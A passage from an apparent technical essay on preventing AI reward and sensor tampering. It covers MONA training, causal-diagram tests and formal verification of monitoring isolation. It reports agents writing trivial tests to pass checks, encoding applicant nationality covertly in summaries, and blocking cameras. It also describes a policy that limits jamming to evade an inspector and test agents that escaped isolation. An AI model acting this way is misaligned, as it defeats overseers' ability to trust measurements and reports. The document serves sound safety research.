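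In the earlier example, the software agent can switch off its log at D1 and take a forbidden shortcut at D2. Under ordinary training, it has an incentive to switch off the log because the unlogged shortcut later earns 1. Under MONA, the reward at D1 depends only on the overseer's judgment of that choice. An overseer who sees no good reason to switch off the log can give a low reward without predicting what the agent would do next. If the log stays on, the shortcut earns 0 at D2 and the proper method earns 0.5, so the agent uses the proper method.

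If the log is off for some other reason, the shortcut earns 1 at D2 and the agent takes it. MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to tamper within a single step, as in the original tank, where the operator jams the gauge and collects the reward in one move. Jamming earns 0.9 and venting earns 0.6, so the operator prefers venting only if the overseer's approval of venting exceeds that of jamming by more than 0.3. The agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

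### The blocked camera

The main test of sensor tampering is a grid with two boxes and a camera, where an agent that blocks the camera can collect the reward for a box twice.

Farquhar and colleagues used a 4 × 4 grid with the hole in one corner, random starting positions and at most 50 steps per episode. To simulate the overseer, they first defined an ideal reward, which the agent never saw, of +1 for the first box and −1 for every further box. Then they computed how much future ideal reward a perfectly behaved agent could expect from each position, and used that as the approval. They added random noise to the approval to imitate a less competent overseer.

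The agent was a table of values rather than a neural network, so the researchers could set its horizon, the number of steps ahead it optimised, to exactly what they wanted, from 1 (MONA) up to the full episode (ordinary reinforcement learning). With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed a single box into the hole and left the camera alone. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed strongly at some horizon without blocking the camera.

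Without MONA's approval, agents needed a longer horizon before they could do the task at all. But they blocked the camera less than agents with very noisy approval, so poor oversight can lead to more tampering than no oversight.

In a modified grid, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could optimise before it began to tamper. Designers of real systems wouldn't know how long the shortest successful tampering plan is, so they would have to guess cautiously.

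The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks trained by PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm. Over 10 runs of each kind, MONA agents learned to push one box, while ordinary agents learned to block the camera. To check whether the MONA agents had simply never discovered camera blocking, the researchers started MONA from a network that already blocked the camera every time. Training removed the behavior in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. This is the paper's best evidence that the changed objective, and not just limited exploration, is responsible for the difference.

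### The language model experiments

The other two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks and gave MONA and ordinary training the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the programming task, where the model writes its own tests, one problem asked for code that sorts a list. The ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten random seeds for each method, the MONA model scored lower than the ordinarily trained model on its own tests but higher on the held-out ones. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

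In the loan task, a model that ignores nationality can agree with the biased answers at most 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored roughly 0.4, while the ordinary model scored higher. Changing the nationality on the applications lowered the ordinary model's score but did not affect the MONA model's. Early in training, the ordinary model's slanted summaries also worked on a frozen copy of the original model, so no coordination between the two steps was necessary. Later, the ordinary model did much better with its own summaries than the frozen copy did, which suggests that the ordinary model had learned to decode them.

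Farquhar and colleagues also tested two agents in repeated auctions, expecting them to learn to take turns winning at very low prices under ordinary training but not under MONA. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so the two methods gave the same result. The researchers left this environment out of the main paper. In the tasks that did show a difference, they had built in a profitable two-step trick, so the results give little information about how often such tricks arise in ordinary training.

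### How much the approval may depend on results

MONA's protection depends heavily on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would collect, a MONA agent becomes optimal for the original reward. They offer this as proof that short-sighted training can produce a fully competent agent. But if the original reward has a loophole, the optimal policy exploits it. In the camera grid, approval calculated from the observed reward would teach the agent to block the camera one approved step at a time.

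In the loan task, the incentive returned when approval depended on the observed outcome. A frozen model finished the task from the agent's summary, and its score replaced the overseer's judgement as the approval. The agent soon learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen model acted on it, though nobody intended it to. In the diagram, approval that observes the outcome restores the path from the first action, through the summary and the decision, to a utility node of the first action.

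Farquhar and colleagues rank ways to construct approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is an overseer who predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help them. Next is an overseer who judges how useful the step would be to the agent, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. Asking a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, allows more ambitious plans, but traders who notice a hidden signal might trade on it without telling anyone. The method that depends most on results has the overseer play out the whole episode and score what happened, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

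*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and replaces the calculated approval with a learned one. It examines the same open problem, that the guarantees may weaken as approval comes to depend on achieved outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 criticism of short-sighted training, that a model trained this way might still learn to pursue goals of its own while it works. They accept that MONA removes only the encouragement that reinforcement learning gives to multi-step tampering. A model that picked up such a tendency elsewhere could keep it, and the diagram can't show whether a trained model has done so.

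The theorem also does not rule out tampering by luck. An action that looks good to the overseer now may happen to create an opportunity to tamper later, which the agent may then take. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a training process that searches for such plans, but they could not prove a general guarantee.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. MONA's developers give the example of the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players until after the game. Because of this drawback, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring and fixing individual problems would be enough.

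## Two properties a verifier can prove: no gain and no access

The objectives in the previous section leave the tank's operator able to jam the gauge but take away what it would gain. An engineer could ask for something stronger, that nothing the operator does can affect the gauge. A verifier can prove either property by showing that a path is missing from a diagram:

- No gain: no directed path leads from the decision D through the gauge's condition C to the utility U.
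- No access: no directed path leads from D to C.

No access implies no gain, because any path from D through C must first reach C. The converse is false, because the path-specific objective removes the gain but leaves the arrow D → C in place.

No gain is a property of the utility U, which would be the same if C took the value that another decision would give it. To predict that the operator won't tamper, the engineer also has to know that the operator pursues U and chooses well. An operator that had learned to pursue the displayed reading instead would still gain by jamming the gauge, and a half-trained operator might jam it by mistake.

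No access means that no decision changes C. Formally, C_d(ε) = C(ε) for every decision d and every setting ε of the noise. This condition doesn't involve the utility, so it holds whatever the operator wants, even if the operator acts at random or tries to break the gauge.

### Venting that breaks the gauge

Proving no gain doesn't guarantee that the gauge stays intact, even if the objective is right and the agent is optimal. The path-specific objective scores the reading that the gauge would give if the operator had waited. Suppose that venting shakes the pipe so hard that the gauge sticks on "safe". The objective doesn't depend on the gauge's actual condition, so the expected utilities stay at 0.5 for waiting, 0.6 for venting and 0.4 for jamming. The operator has no control incentive on the gauge, yet its only optimal policy is to vent, which breaks the gauge every time.

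Just after venting, the stuck gauge happens to be right, because the tank is safe. But suppose the pressure builds up again, and by the next morning the tank is safe only half the time. An accurate gauge would show when it is unsafe, but the stuck gauge shows "safe" every morning and is wrong half the time.

The objective also gives the operator no reason to keep the gauge intact. Suppose the operator could do so by venting gently, with a penalty of 0.45. Gentle venting would score 0.55 and hard venting 0.6, so it would still vent hard.

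Carey describes such cases with the impact incentive. His definition uses a baseline policy, a measure of distance between values of the variable, and a threshold above zero. There is an impact incentive on C if every optimal policy puts C further from its baseline value than the threshold for at least one setting of the noise. In the tank example, let the baseline policy be to wait, and let the distance be 1 if two values of C differ and 0 if they match. The only optimal policy puts C at distance 1 from its baseline value, so there is an impact incentive on C for any threshold below 1.

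Setting 3, in which the loss from jamming exceeded the gain, was the opposite case. The operator had a control incentive on the gauge but left it alone, so there was no impact incentive relative to waiting.

The graphical test for an impact incentive is looser than the path test. A graph admits an impact incentive on C if and only if C and some utility node are both reachable from D, and the path to the utility need not pass through C. If C isn't reachable, no policy can change it. If no utility node is reachable, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, and the baseline is at distance zero from itself. If both are reachable, Carey again uses a copying model to show that an incentive is possible. The model copies the decision along one path to C and along another to U, so every optimal policy sets C to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 sets it to 0.

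In any decision worth analysing, the agent's choice affects its utility. The test then depends only on whether C is reachable from that choice, so the graph rules out an impact incentive on the gauge exactly when it shows no access.

No access also depends less on how an analyst draws the agent. Carey gives an example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, of a Q-learning system. If the analyst gives the agent the real reward as its utility, the next state of the world lies on a path from decision to utility, so the graph admits a control incentive on it. The analyst could instead define the agent as only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated value. That estimate depends on the present state and the action, so the next state is no longer on any path to the utility and the control incentive disappears. Both diagrams describe the same system and include the arrow from the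 decision to the next state, so the test for no access gives the same result for both.

### Paying the operator to leave the gauge alone

A designer who worries about side effects can subtract a penalty, called an impact measure, when the agent moves a variable away from its baseline. Suppose the operator loses 0.2 whenever the gauge ends up in a different condition than it would have if the operator had waited.

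| Objective | wait | vent hard | vent gently | jam | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path-specific | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.4 | vent hard |
| Path-specific, with the penalty | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.2 | vent gently |

The penalty works here, but it adds the path D → C → penalty → U, and the control incentive on the gauge returns. If the operator vented gently but the gauge were in the condition that hard venting would produce, utility would fall from 0.55 to 0.35. The operator now gains by keeping the gauge near its baseline, and what the operator will do to keep it there depends on which baseline is chosen.

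Suppose a technician is due to replace the gauge, and the operator can lock the cabinet, which reduces what it earns by 0.05. If the baseline is the gauge's condition at the start, a new gauge counts as a change and incurs the 0.2 penalty. The operator then locks the cabinet, because that earns 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5, while letting the technician in earns 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35. If the baseline is the condition the gauge would be in had the operator waited, it includes the replacement, so letting the technician in earns 0.55 and locking the cabinet earns 0.55 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.3. But this baseline also penalizes an operator for repairing a gauge that was about to fail by itself, because the gauge would have been broken had the operator waited.

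The penalty also shares a problem with path-specific objectives, because nobody can observe what condition the same gauge would have been in after a different action. Carey notes that the designer can instead compare how often gauges stick after venting with how often they stick after waiting, since experiments can measure both frequencies. Someone still has to inspect the gauges to count the stuck ones, so the penalty depends on another measurement, which needs the same tests.

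Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the concern is deliberate manipulation and drift in the variable is acceptable, and impact measures when the variable should stay where it is. Drift in people's tastes may be harmless, but engineers want a gauge to stay accurate. If they can mount the gauge so that neither jamming nor venting can affect it, they don't need an impact penalty.

### Getting the graph from a formal model

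A verifier can't simply trust a hand-drawn diagram, but if the world model is a set of explicit update functions, a program can derive the diagram from them. *Causality & Control Flow* (2019) restates the rule that a causal model induces a graph with an arrow from X to Y exactly when the function that computes Y depends on X. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) uses a construction of this kind for models of computer systems. It creates one causal variable for each component and takes the functions from the rules for which components influence which.

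Suppose the engineer has sealed the gauge, so the operator can only wait or vent, and has written a model that advances in steps. The model includes B, the shaking of the pipe.

| Variable | Its next value depends on |
| --- | --- |
| S, the true state | S and D |
| B, the shaking of the pipe | D |
| C, the condition of the gauge | C and B |
| M, the reading | S and C |

The function for C doesn't read D, so checking that function alone would find nothing wrong. To find delayed effects, the verifier runs the path test's forward search on this table, with one round for each time step. The first round marks S and B, whose functions read D. The second marks C, whose function reads B, and M, whose function reads S. The third marks nothing new, so the search stops.

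The procedure marks every variable that some decision might influence at a later time. It marks the gauge because of the path D₁ → B₂ → C₃, where the subscripts count steps. If the engineer moves the gauge to its own stand, the function for C takes only C as input, and the procedure marks only S, B and M.

No path leads from any decision at any step to an unmarked variable, so by Galles and Pearl's result no decision can change that variable. This holds whatever the operator chooses, so the verifier doesn't need a model of the operator's policy.

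The engineer can also search backward from C. After the move, C has no other causes in the model, so the proof depends on a single line of the table. The result for the gauge would hold even if the model of the tank were badly wrong about how pressure builds up. Proving no gain usually requires more of the model to be right. If the path is missing because nothing leads from C to the utility, the lists for the utility and all its ancestors have to be complete.

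It is often hard to tell whether a function depends on something it reads. If the function for C were C + 0 × B, it would read B, but B would never affect the result. The verifier can list B as a dependency anyway, since an unnecessary arrow can only produce a false alarm. A missed dependency, however, can make the verifier's conclusion wrong, and dependencies in programs can be easy to miss. For instance, if a line of code runs only after a vent, the variable it sets depends on D, even if D doesn't appear in that line. Two components may also affect each other through a shared file or block of memory.

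Programs that the agent writes are harder to list. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean warns that handling causal factors properly in such models is very tricky and requires an analyst to treat programs as explicit inputs to the system. For example, if a coding agent saves a script that changes a log after the agent finishes, a model that records only the agent's direct commands would miss the change.

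The list for a whole system can also contain a path that appears in none of its parts. Suppose the pump's manufacturer supplies a model in which venting lowers the supply voltage, and the gauge's manufacturer supplies one in which the gauge sticks at low voltage. Neither model has a path from D to C, but the combined model does. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* gives a format for building models from parts that recur at each step. The format suits this procedure because it allows a part to have inputs with no stated function or probability distribution, and the procedure uses neither. But the verifier has to run the search again on the assembled model.

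The method suits models with separate, readable functions. In a world model that is one large neural network, each predicted variable normally depends on every input, so the procedure marks everything. To get a "no path" result from a learned model, designers have to build the separation into its structure.

### Noninterference

Computer security researchers have studied the same property since 1982, when Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference as a formal foundation for security policies, such as those that protect military secrets. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, groups users into security domains and says that domain u doesn't interfere with domain v if nothing u does can influence what v later sees.

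Rushby's formal version compares two histories. Let α be a sequence of actions by everyone, and let purge(α, v) be the same sequence after deleting the actions of every domain that must not interfere with v. The system is secure if every action a by v gives the same output after both sequences:

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a),

where s₀ is the initial state and run gives the state after a sequence of actions.

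For the tank, let u be the operator and v a technician who tests the gauge by connecting it to a source of unsafe pressure. If we delete the operator's actions from the history, the gauge shows "unsafe", as it should. If the history includes the operator's vent on the original mounting, the gauge shows "safe". The outputs differ, so the operator interferes with the gauge.

Pearl's causal models lead to the same result. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) shows how to convert any such system into a structural causal model. It proves that the system has interference exactly when the protected inputs have a causal effect on the visible outputs for some fixed setting of the other inputs. When the goal is secrecy, the protected input is a secret and the visible outputs are what an outsider sees. In the tank example, the protected input is the operator's action and the visible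 output is the technician's test.

Nobody can check infinitely many histories one at a time. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding method replaces the condition on histories with three conditions on single steps, which rely on a definition of the technician's view of a state. Rushby proves that the system is secure if states with the same view give the technician the same test results, any action applied to two states with the same view produces two states that also share a view, and the operator's actions never change the view.

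The shaken gauge fails these conditions however the engineer defines the view. If the view includes the shaking B, a vent changes it. If the view includes only C, a still pipe and a shaking pipe look the same to the technician, but one step later the gauge has stuck in only one case. Rushby had a computer check his version of the theorem. His version is longer because it also covers policies with permitted channels.

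Permission systems can't replace noninterference. Rushby points out that older policies were written in terms of access control, a mechanism that decides who may read or write what, and that a system could fully satisfy such a policy and still be obviously insecure. In the shaken gauge example, the operator could obey an access list that forbids it to write to the gauge and still affect the gauge through the pipe by venting the tank. "No access" here rules out every way of influencing the gauge, including through the pipe.

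Engineers usually want the operator to influence the reading, provided it does so through the tank. Rushby calls such requirements channel control. In his example, an encryption device, messages may pass from the private side to the public side only through the encryption unit or through a bypass for address headers. One early method for verifying such designs was to remove the permitted channels and prove that nothing else connected the two sides. This resembles deleting the arrow S → M and searching for another path from the decision to the reading. Rushby reports that researchers found a subtle flaw in the method. Deleting an arrow from a diagram leaves every other function unchanged, but removing a component from a real system may change how the rest of it behaves.

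Watching the operator isn't enough to establish noninterference. A monitor can check whether the tank is safe as a run goes on, but showing that the operator doesn't affect the gauge requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under other decisions, which the record of a single run doesn't contain.

### A gauge that is nearly isolated

Real seals sometimes fail, so the arrow from D to C may remain but rarely matter. The bound below is an original derivation rather than a published theorem. For a policy π and an alternative decision d, the size of the effect through the gauge satisfies

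|E_π[U] − E_π[U_{C_d}]| ≤ (u_max − u_min) × P(C_d ≠ C),

where u_max and u_min are the highest and lowest values that U can take, and C is the gauge's condition under the policy's own decision.

To prove this, we hold the noise fixed. If d would leave the gauge in the condition it already has, replacing C with C_d doesn't change the utility. Otherwise, the utility can change by at most u_max − u_min. Averaged over the noise, the change is therefore at most u_max − u_min times the probability that the conditions differ.

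Under the tank's original objective, the operator's utility is the actual reading minus the penalties for its actions. Suppose a sealed gauge resists jamming 99 times in 100, so that P(C_jam ≠ C_wait) = 0.01. Utility lies between −0.4 (an "unsafe" reading after venting) and 1, a range of 1.4, so the gain through the gauge is at most 1.4 × 0.01 = 0.014. An attempt to jam carries a penalty of 0.1, so it can't be better than waiting. The attempt has an expected utility of 0.505 − 0.1 = 0.405, of which the gauge contributes 0.005. Venting has an expected utility of 0.6, so the operator vents.

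Four things can spoil this reassurance.

- The operator may know when the seal has failed. If a light comes on whenever jamming would work, the operator earns 0.9 by jamming on those days and 0.6 by venting, so it jams. The bound of 0.014 still holds on average over all days, but on the days when the light is on, the effect through the gauge is 0.5.
- The operator may try again. If a jam lasts and each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.01, 100 attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The bound rises to about 0.89.
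- Experiments may not reveal the probability. Suppose that 2 gauges in 100 stick after waiting, and 3 in 100 after an attempt to jam. The difference is 0.01, but the attempt could have freed some gauges and jammed others. The probability that the two decisions give the same gauge different conditions could lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05. A cautious engineer would use 0.05, which gives a bound of 0.07.
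- The stakes may be large. If the utility included a bonus of 1,000 for a "safe" reading, a probability of 0.01 would allow a gain of about 10.

Even without the utility, the probability of 0.01 limits how often jamming changes the gauge, whatever the operator's reasons, so it is an approximate form of no access.

### What the certificate states

The verifier's proof, or certificate, has the form "if these premises hold, then this conclusion follows". For the gauge on its own stand, it would read:

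*If C covers everything that can come between the pressure and the display, if the model lists every cause of C and of C's ancestors, if the operator acts on the world only through D, and if the proof checker is sound, then no sequence of decisions by the operator changes C.*

The certificate for no gain needs more premises and supports a weaker conclusion.

| | No access | No gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
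| Missing path | from D to C | from D through C to U |
| Lists of causes that must be complete | those of C and its ancestors | those of the utility and its ancestors, if the break lies between C and U |
| Must U be the objective that the agent pursues? | no | yes |
| Must the agent choose well by that objective? | no | yes |
| Conclusion about the agent | nothing it does can change C | it can't raise its score through its effect on C |
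| Side effects on C | ruled out | still possible |

No row covers whether the gauge works. If the gauge was stuck before the operator arrived, the operator can't make it worse, so the certificate is true but useless. To conclude that the reading matches the actual state of the tank, the engineer also needs the premise that the gauge starts out accurate and doesn't fail by itself. The log and the evaluator each need a similar premise, on its own line in the certificate. The premises about causes and about the agent are factual claims, so engineers have to support them with experiments and evidence about training.

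Often the engineer can't prove no access, as with a human rater or a gauge that very high pressure can burst. The engineer can instead prove no gain, use the bound, or prove something narrower, such as that the operator never lets the pressure get high enough to burst the gauge, though that narrower proof relies on the model of the tank.

### Where the system ends and the world begins

Anyone who writes a world model has to decide what counts as outside the AI system. If the computer that runs the tank's operator shares a power line with the gauge, heavy computation might disturb the gauge even when the operator issues no command. A model that represents the operator only by its commands has no variable for this disturbance. The premise that the operator acts only through D would then be false, so the proof would be valid but wouldn't apply to the real tank.

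*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), the clearest recent follow-up, makes this premise explicit. It verifies the software framework through which an AI agent acts and leaves the AI itself unverified. The proof treats the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any action the framework's interface accepts. The verifier must show that the framework enforces its policy for every such action. The proof therefore covers every training method and every strategy, as the argument for no access does.

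The proof has two layers. First, the verifier proves that an abstract machine, which describes what the framework may do, obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. A second proof shows that each step of the concrete machine matches some step of the abstract one, so the concrete machine obeys the policy too. Moon and Varshney did this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, for a small agent framework called PocketFlow. They believe it is the first proof of this kind for an agent framework. The larger frameworks in common use have not yet been verified this way.

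Their guarantee assumes effect exclusivity, meaning that every externally visible effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface and the model represents it as an event. The proof does not cover bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware, and Moon and Varshney recommend placing an ordinary sandbox underneath. They mention a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. They also list what an auditor still has to trust, including the policy itself, the relations that connect the two machines, and Dafny's verifier and compiler.

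Moon and Varshney count tampering with monitoring among the failures that such a boundary can stop. For the tank, a verified interface could reject every command to jam the gauge, and the proof would show that no such command gets through. The interface wouldn't help with the shaken gauge, because venting is a permitted command and the proof covers only which commands leave the interface, not what they do to the pipe and the gauge. An engineer needs both a proof that the operator can issue only the listed commands and a model of the tank in which none of those commands reaches the gauge.

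Their method also can't verify properties of content, such as whether a statement is true. It could show that an agent never edits a log through the interface, but not that a report the agent is allowed to write is honest.

The most direct criticism of the guaranteed-safe programme is that it relies on a model. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if none of the models an agent can hold describes how the world really works. In its analysis of deception, a deceptive policy can count as verified and optimal because the agent is stuck with a belief that understates the risk of detection.

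This objection is strongest when the verifier relies on the same model that the agent learned. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require that, and their run-time monitor might catch a wrong model, but only if its instruments work. The no-access property is less exposed to the objection because it depends only on what the model says about the causes of the gauge, though a mistake there would still invalidate a proof of it.

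*Epistemic Traps* also objects that the framework verifies a fixed pair of policy and model. An agent that keeps learning could later settle into a stable but misaligned pattern of behaviour that the original proof did not cover. This is a serious problem for a proof about one particular policy, but it matters much less for no access. That property covers every policy the agent might adopt, so only a change in the model or the world can undermine it.

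*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that cites 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe. Errors in observation can pass into the model's state and memory, then into decisions, and survive when the model updates. For example, if a tank's gauge sticks on "safe", a model trained on its readings could predict the next reading perfectly and still be wrong about the tank.

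Others expect verification to cover parts of a system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It says verification can't eliminate every risk but can secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components. It also predicts that AI coding agents will make proofs much less work to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal needs this, since writing proofs by hand has been the bottleneck. Moon and Varshney used language models to write their specification and proofs. To keep the specification from merely restating the code, they withheld information from the step that derived the safety properties and added checks that reject empty specifications.

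An instrument is a good candidate for such partial verification. If the engineer writes the functions for the gauge and its ancestors by hand and trains the rest of the world model on data, retraining can't add an arrow into the gauge's condition. The engineer then has to repeat the proof of no access only when someone changes the hardware or the commands.

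## Whether the diagram matches the world

The proof that no command can affect the gauge depends on a list, written by people, of everything that can affect it. If they leave out a cause, the path test still runs and the proof is still valid, but neither describes the real tank. Missing arrows and missing variables are the most serious mistakes, because unnecessary arrows only produce false alarms.

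### A model without the gauge's condition

Suppose an engineer draws a diagram of the original tank without considering that someone might jam the gauge. The diagram leaves out the variable C, so the reading M depends only on the tank's true state S. The costs are the same as in setting 1.

| Decision | Expected utility in the engineer's model | Expected utility with the real tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
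| wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| vent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| jam | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The engineer's model predicts that the operator will vent, but the real operator jams the gauge. Because the model is wrong only about jamming, it would perfectly match years of records from operators who waited or vented. A single jam could expose the mistake if someone then found that the tank was unsafe while the gauge showed "safe".

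The path test doesn't help, because the only route through the instruments in the smaller diagram is D → S → M → U, which the designer intended. The stricter check on the reading is to delete S → M and look for another route from the decision to M, and there is none. The engineer would conclude that the operator can't change how the reading depends on the tank.

An engineer can safely leave out a variable by drawing an arrow from each of its causes to each of its effects. Removing C this way replaces D → C → M with D → M, and the stricter check finds the new arrow. The engineer's mistake was to remove C without adding that arrow.

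### Models that predict equally well

Better predictions don't necessarily fix the diagram. Carey gives two models in which a decision D is 0 or 1 and a variable W copies it. In one model the utility is U = W + D, and in the other it is U = 2D.

| | U = W + D | U = 2D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W and U when D = 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| W and U when D = 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| U when D = 1 but W is as under D = 0 | 1 | 2 |
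| Control incentive on W | yes | none |

The two models give the same probabilities for D, W and U under any policy, and the best choice in both is D = 1. But only the first model has an arrow from W to U, so only the first has a control incentive on W. Suppose W is the gauge's condition and D is the command to jam it. The first model could describe an installation where the reward program gives one point for the command and another for the jammed gauge. The second could describe one where the program gives both points for the command, regardless of the gauge's condition.

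No amount of data on the agent's choices and rewards can distinguish these installations. To tell them apart, someone has to change W without changing D. For example, they could repair the gauge after a jam and check whether the reward falls.

Carey points out that decision analysts have used a weaker definition of "causal", which requires only that everything the decision affects lies downstream of it. Under that definition, both diagrams are acceptable pictures of the first situation. An engineer who borrows a diagram from that literature should therefore check which definition its author used.

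Another of Carey's pairs differs only in the direction of one arrow. For the tank, suppose the log and the display always agree, and an evaluator reads only the display. Editing the log changes the verdict if the display copies the log, but not if the log copies the display. Both arrangements produce identical records as long as nobody edits the log.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues argue that analysts can't infer most kinds of incentive without a causal model, but they leave it to future work to establish exactly which kinds need one. An engineer's world model can therefore pass every test of its predictions and still have the wrong arrows for a tampering analysis.

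The problem is worse for a proof of no gain than for a proof of no access. Both of Carey's models have the arrow D → W, so an engineer who asks only whether the decision can affect W gets the same answer from either.

### Merged nodes

Coarse nodes usually make the path test mark too much, but they can also hide a tampering route. If the engineer draws one node T for "the tank and its fittings", covering both the true state S and the gauge's condition C, the diagram becomes D → T → M → U. The path through T looks like the intended route because the operator is supposed to affect the tank.

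Deleting the honest arrow no longer works either, because a single arrow, T → M, carries both the honest signal and the effect of a jam. Deleting it leaves no path from the decision to the reading, so the check passes.

A node also needs an agreed meaning, which includes a way to measure the variable and a way to set it. Suppose one technician calls the gauge working if it responds to a small change in pressure, and another only if it reads correctly near the danger limit. A command that makes the needle stick only at high pressure affects the second technician's variable but not the first's. An engineer using the first definition could correctly omit the arrow from D to C, then wrongly conclude that D cannot affect the gauge near the limit.

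### A hatch that is sometimes open

Some arrows exist only in certain circumstances. Suppose the gauge sits behind a hatch, and the operator can jam it only while the hatch is open. The correct diagram has an arrow from D to C when the hatch is open but not when it is closed, so no single diagram describes both situations exactly.

The cautious approach is to draw every arrow that exists in any circumstance, including one from the hatch H to C. But the test then marks the gauge every day, even if the hatch opens only once a year.

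The engineer could instead certify the closed-hatch diagram and add the premise that the hatch stays closed. That premise needs its own path test, because the operator may be able to influence H. If the operator can report a fault, a technician may open the hatch to inspect the gauge, which would give the operator access to the gauge through the path D₁ → H → C.

Combining circumstances in one diagram can also create a loop. For example, the log might copy the display in normal use, while the display copies the log after a restart. The engineer can remove the loop by using separate nodes for each moment. Carey notes that a fixed graph doesn't suit some problems at all. A probability tree or a game tree may describe these better, because it gives each course of events its own branch.

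*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) proposes an agent that learns such shifts itself. Its world model contains several causal subgraphs, and a hidden "meta state" determines which one applies. The agent uses curiosity-driven experiments to discover the subgraphs and the states that trigger them. Its developers tested it on synthetic tasks and a robot-arm manipulation task. This approach is difficult to use in a safety analysis because the agent has to experiment while the hatch is open to learn that it can then jam the gauge.

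### An inspector who reacts to the policy

A decision node stands for what the agent does on one occasion. People can also react to how the agent generally behaves, and the diagram may have no arrow for that influence.

Suppose an inspector reads the operator's program before each shift and seals the gauge if the program would jam it more than one time in five. The seal makes jamming fail. Because the inspector acts before the operator does, the diagram has an arrow from the inspector's choice to the gauge but none from D to the inspector. The path test therefore finds no control incentive on the inspector's choice.

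| Policy | Gauge | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always jam | sealed | 0.4 |
| Always vent | unsealed | 0.6 |
| Jam one time in five, otherwise vent | unsealed | 0.66 |

The last policy earns 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, the most the operator can earn. If the inspector left the gauge unsealed whatever the program did, the operator would jam every time and earn 0.9. So the operator holds back from jamming to keep the gauge unsealed, which looks exactly like an attempt to influence the inspector. Developers of language models are in a similar position to the inspector if they read samples of a model's behaviour to decide how closely to monitor it.

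The remedy is to treat the whole policy as the decision. The diagram then has an arrow from the policy to the inspector, and the test detects the path from the policy through the inspector, the gauge and the reading to the utility.

Everitt and colleagues suggest using the ordinary single-decision test only when nothing else adapts to the change the analyst is imagining. They illustrate why with actor-critic training, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to predict the resulting reward. The actor's objective is just the critic's score. Because the critic keeps adjusting to the real rewards, the actor behaves as if it had an incentive to control the state of the world, though it has none by the single-decision test.

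### Evidence from design and from experts

Engineers often know that an arrow belongs in the diagram because they built the connection it represents. Carey expects many of the causal relationships that matter for incentives to follow directly from design choices about the agent and its objective. Relying on design knowledge works best for the arrows into the utility node, because if a program computes the reward, an engineer can read the code and list its inputs.

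For arrows that start at the decision, the design shows only the effects that someone intended. To justify leaving out an arrow from D to C, the engineer has to remove the physical means by which D could influence C, for example by giving the gauge its own stand, power supply and wiring. Isolation can fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated test agents had reached outside systems in July. A diagram based on the intended set-up would have had no arrow from the agents' commands to those systems.

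The diagram relies on expert judgement for the parts that nobody designed, such as how a human rater forms an opinion. Carey considers the path test ideal when experts know which variables affect which but can't state the exact functions. If they also know the functions and probabilities, they can compute the incentive from its definition and don't need the test.

Experts are better at listing arrows than at ruling them out, because leaving out an arrow assumes there is no influence, even through actions the expert has never imagined. It helps to have experts write down a reason for each missing arrow on a path to a measuring instrument, and to have a second group look for actions that would get around each reason.

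### What 3,000 clean trials show

Experiments can directly test whether an arrow missing from the diagram should be there. Suppose an engineer picks a command at random, sends it to the tank, and then connects the gauge to a reference pressure to see whether it still works. After 3,000 trials, the gauge has never failed.

If each trial damages the gauge with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

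p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The engineer can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.1%. The bound is roughly 3/n for n clean trials, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

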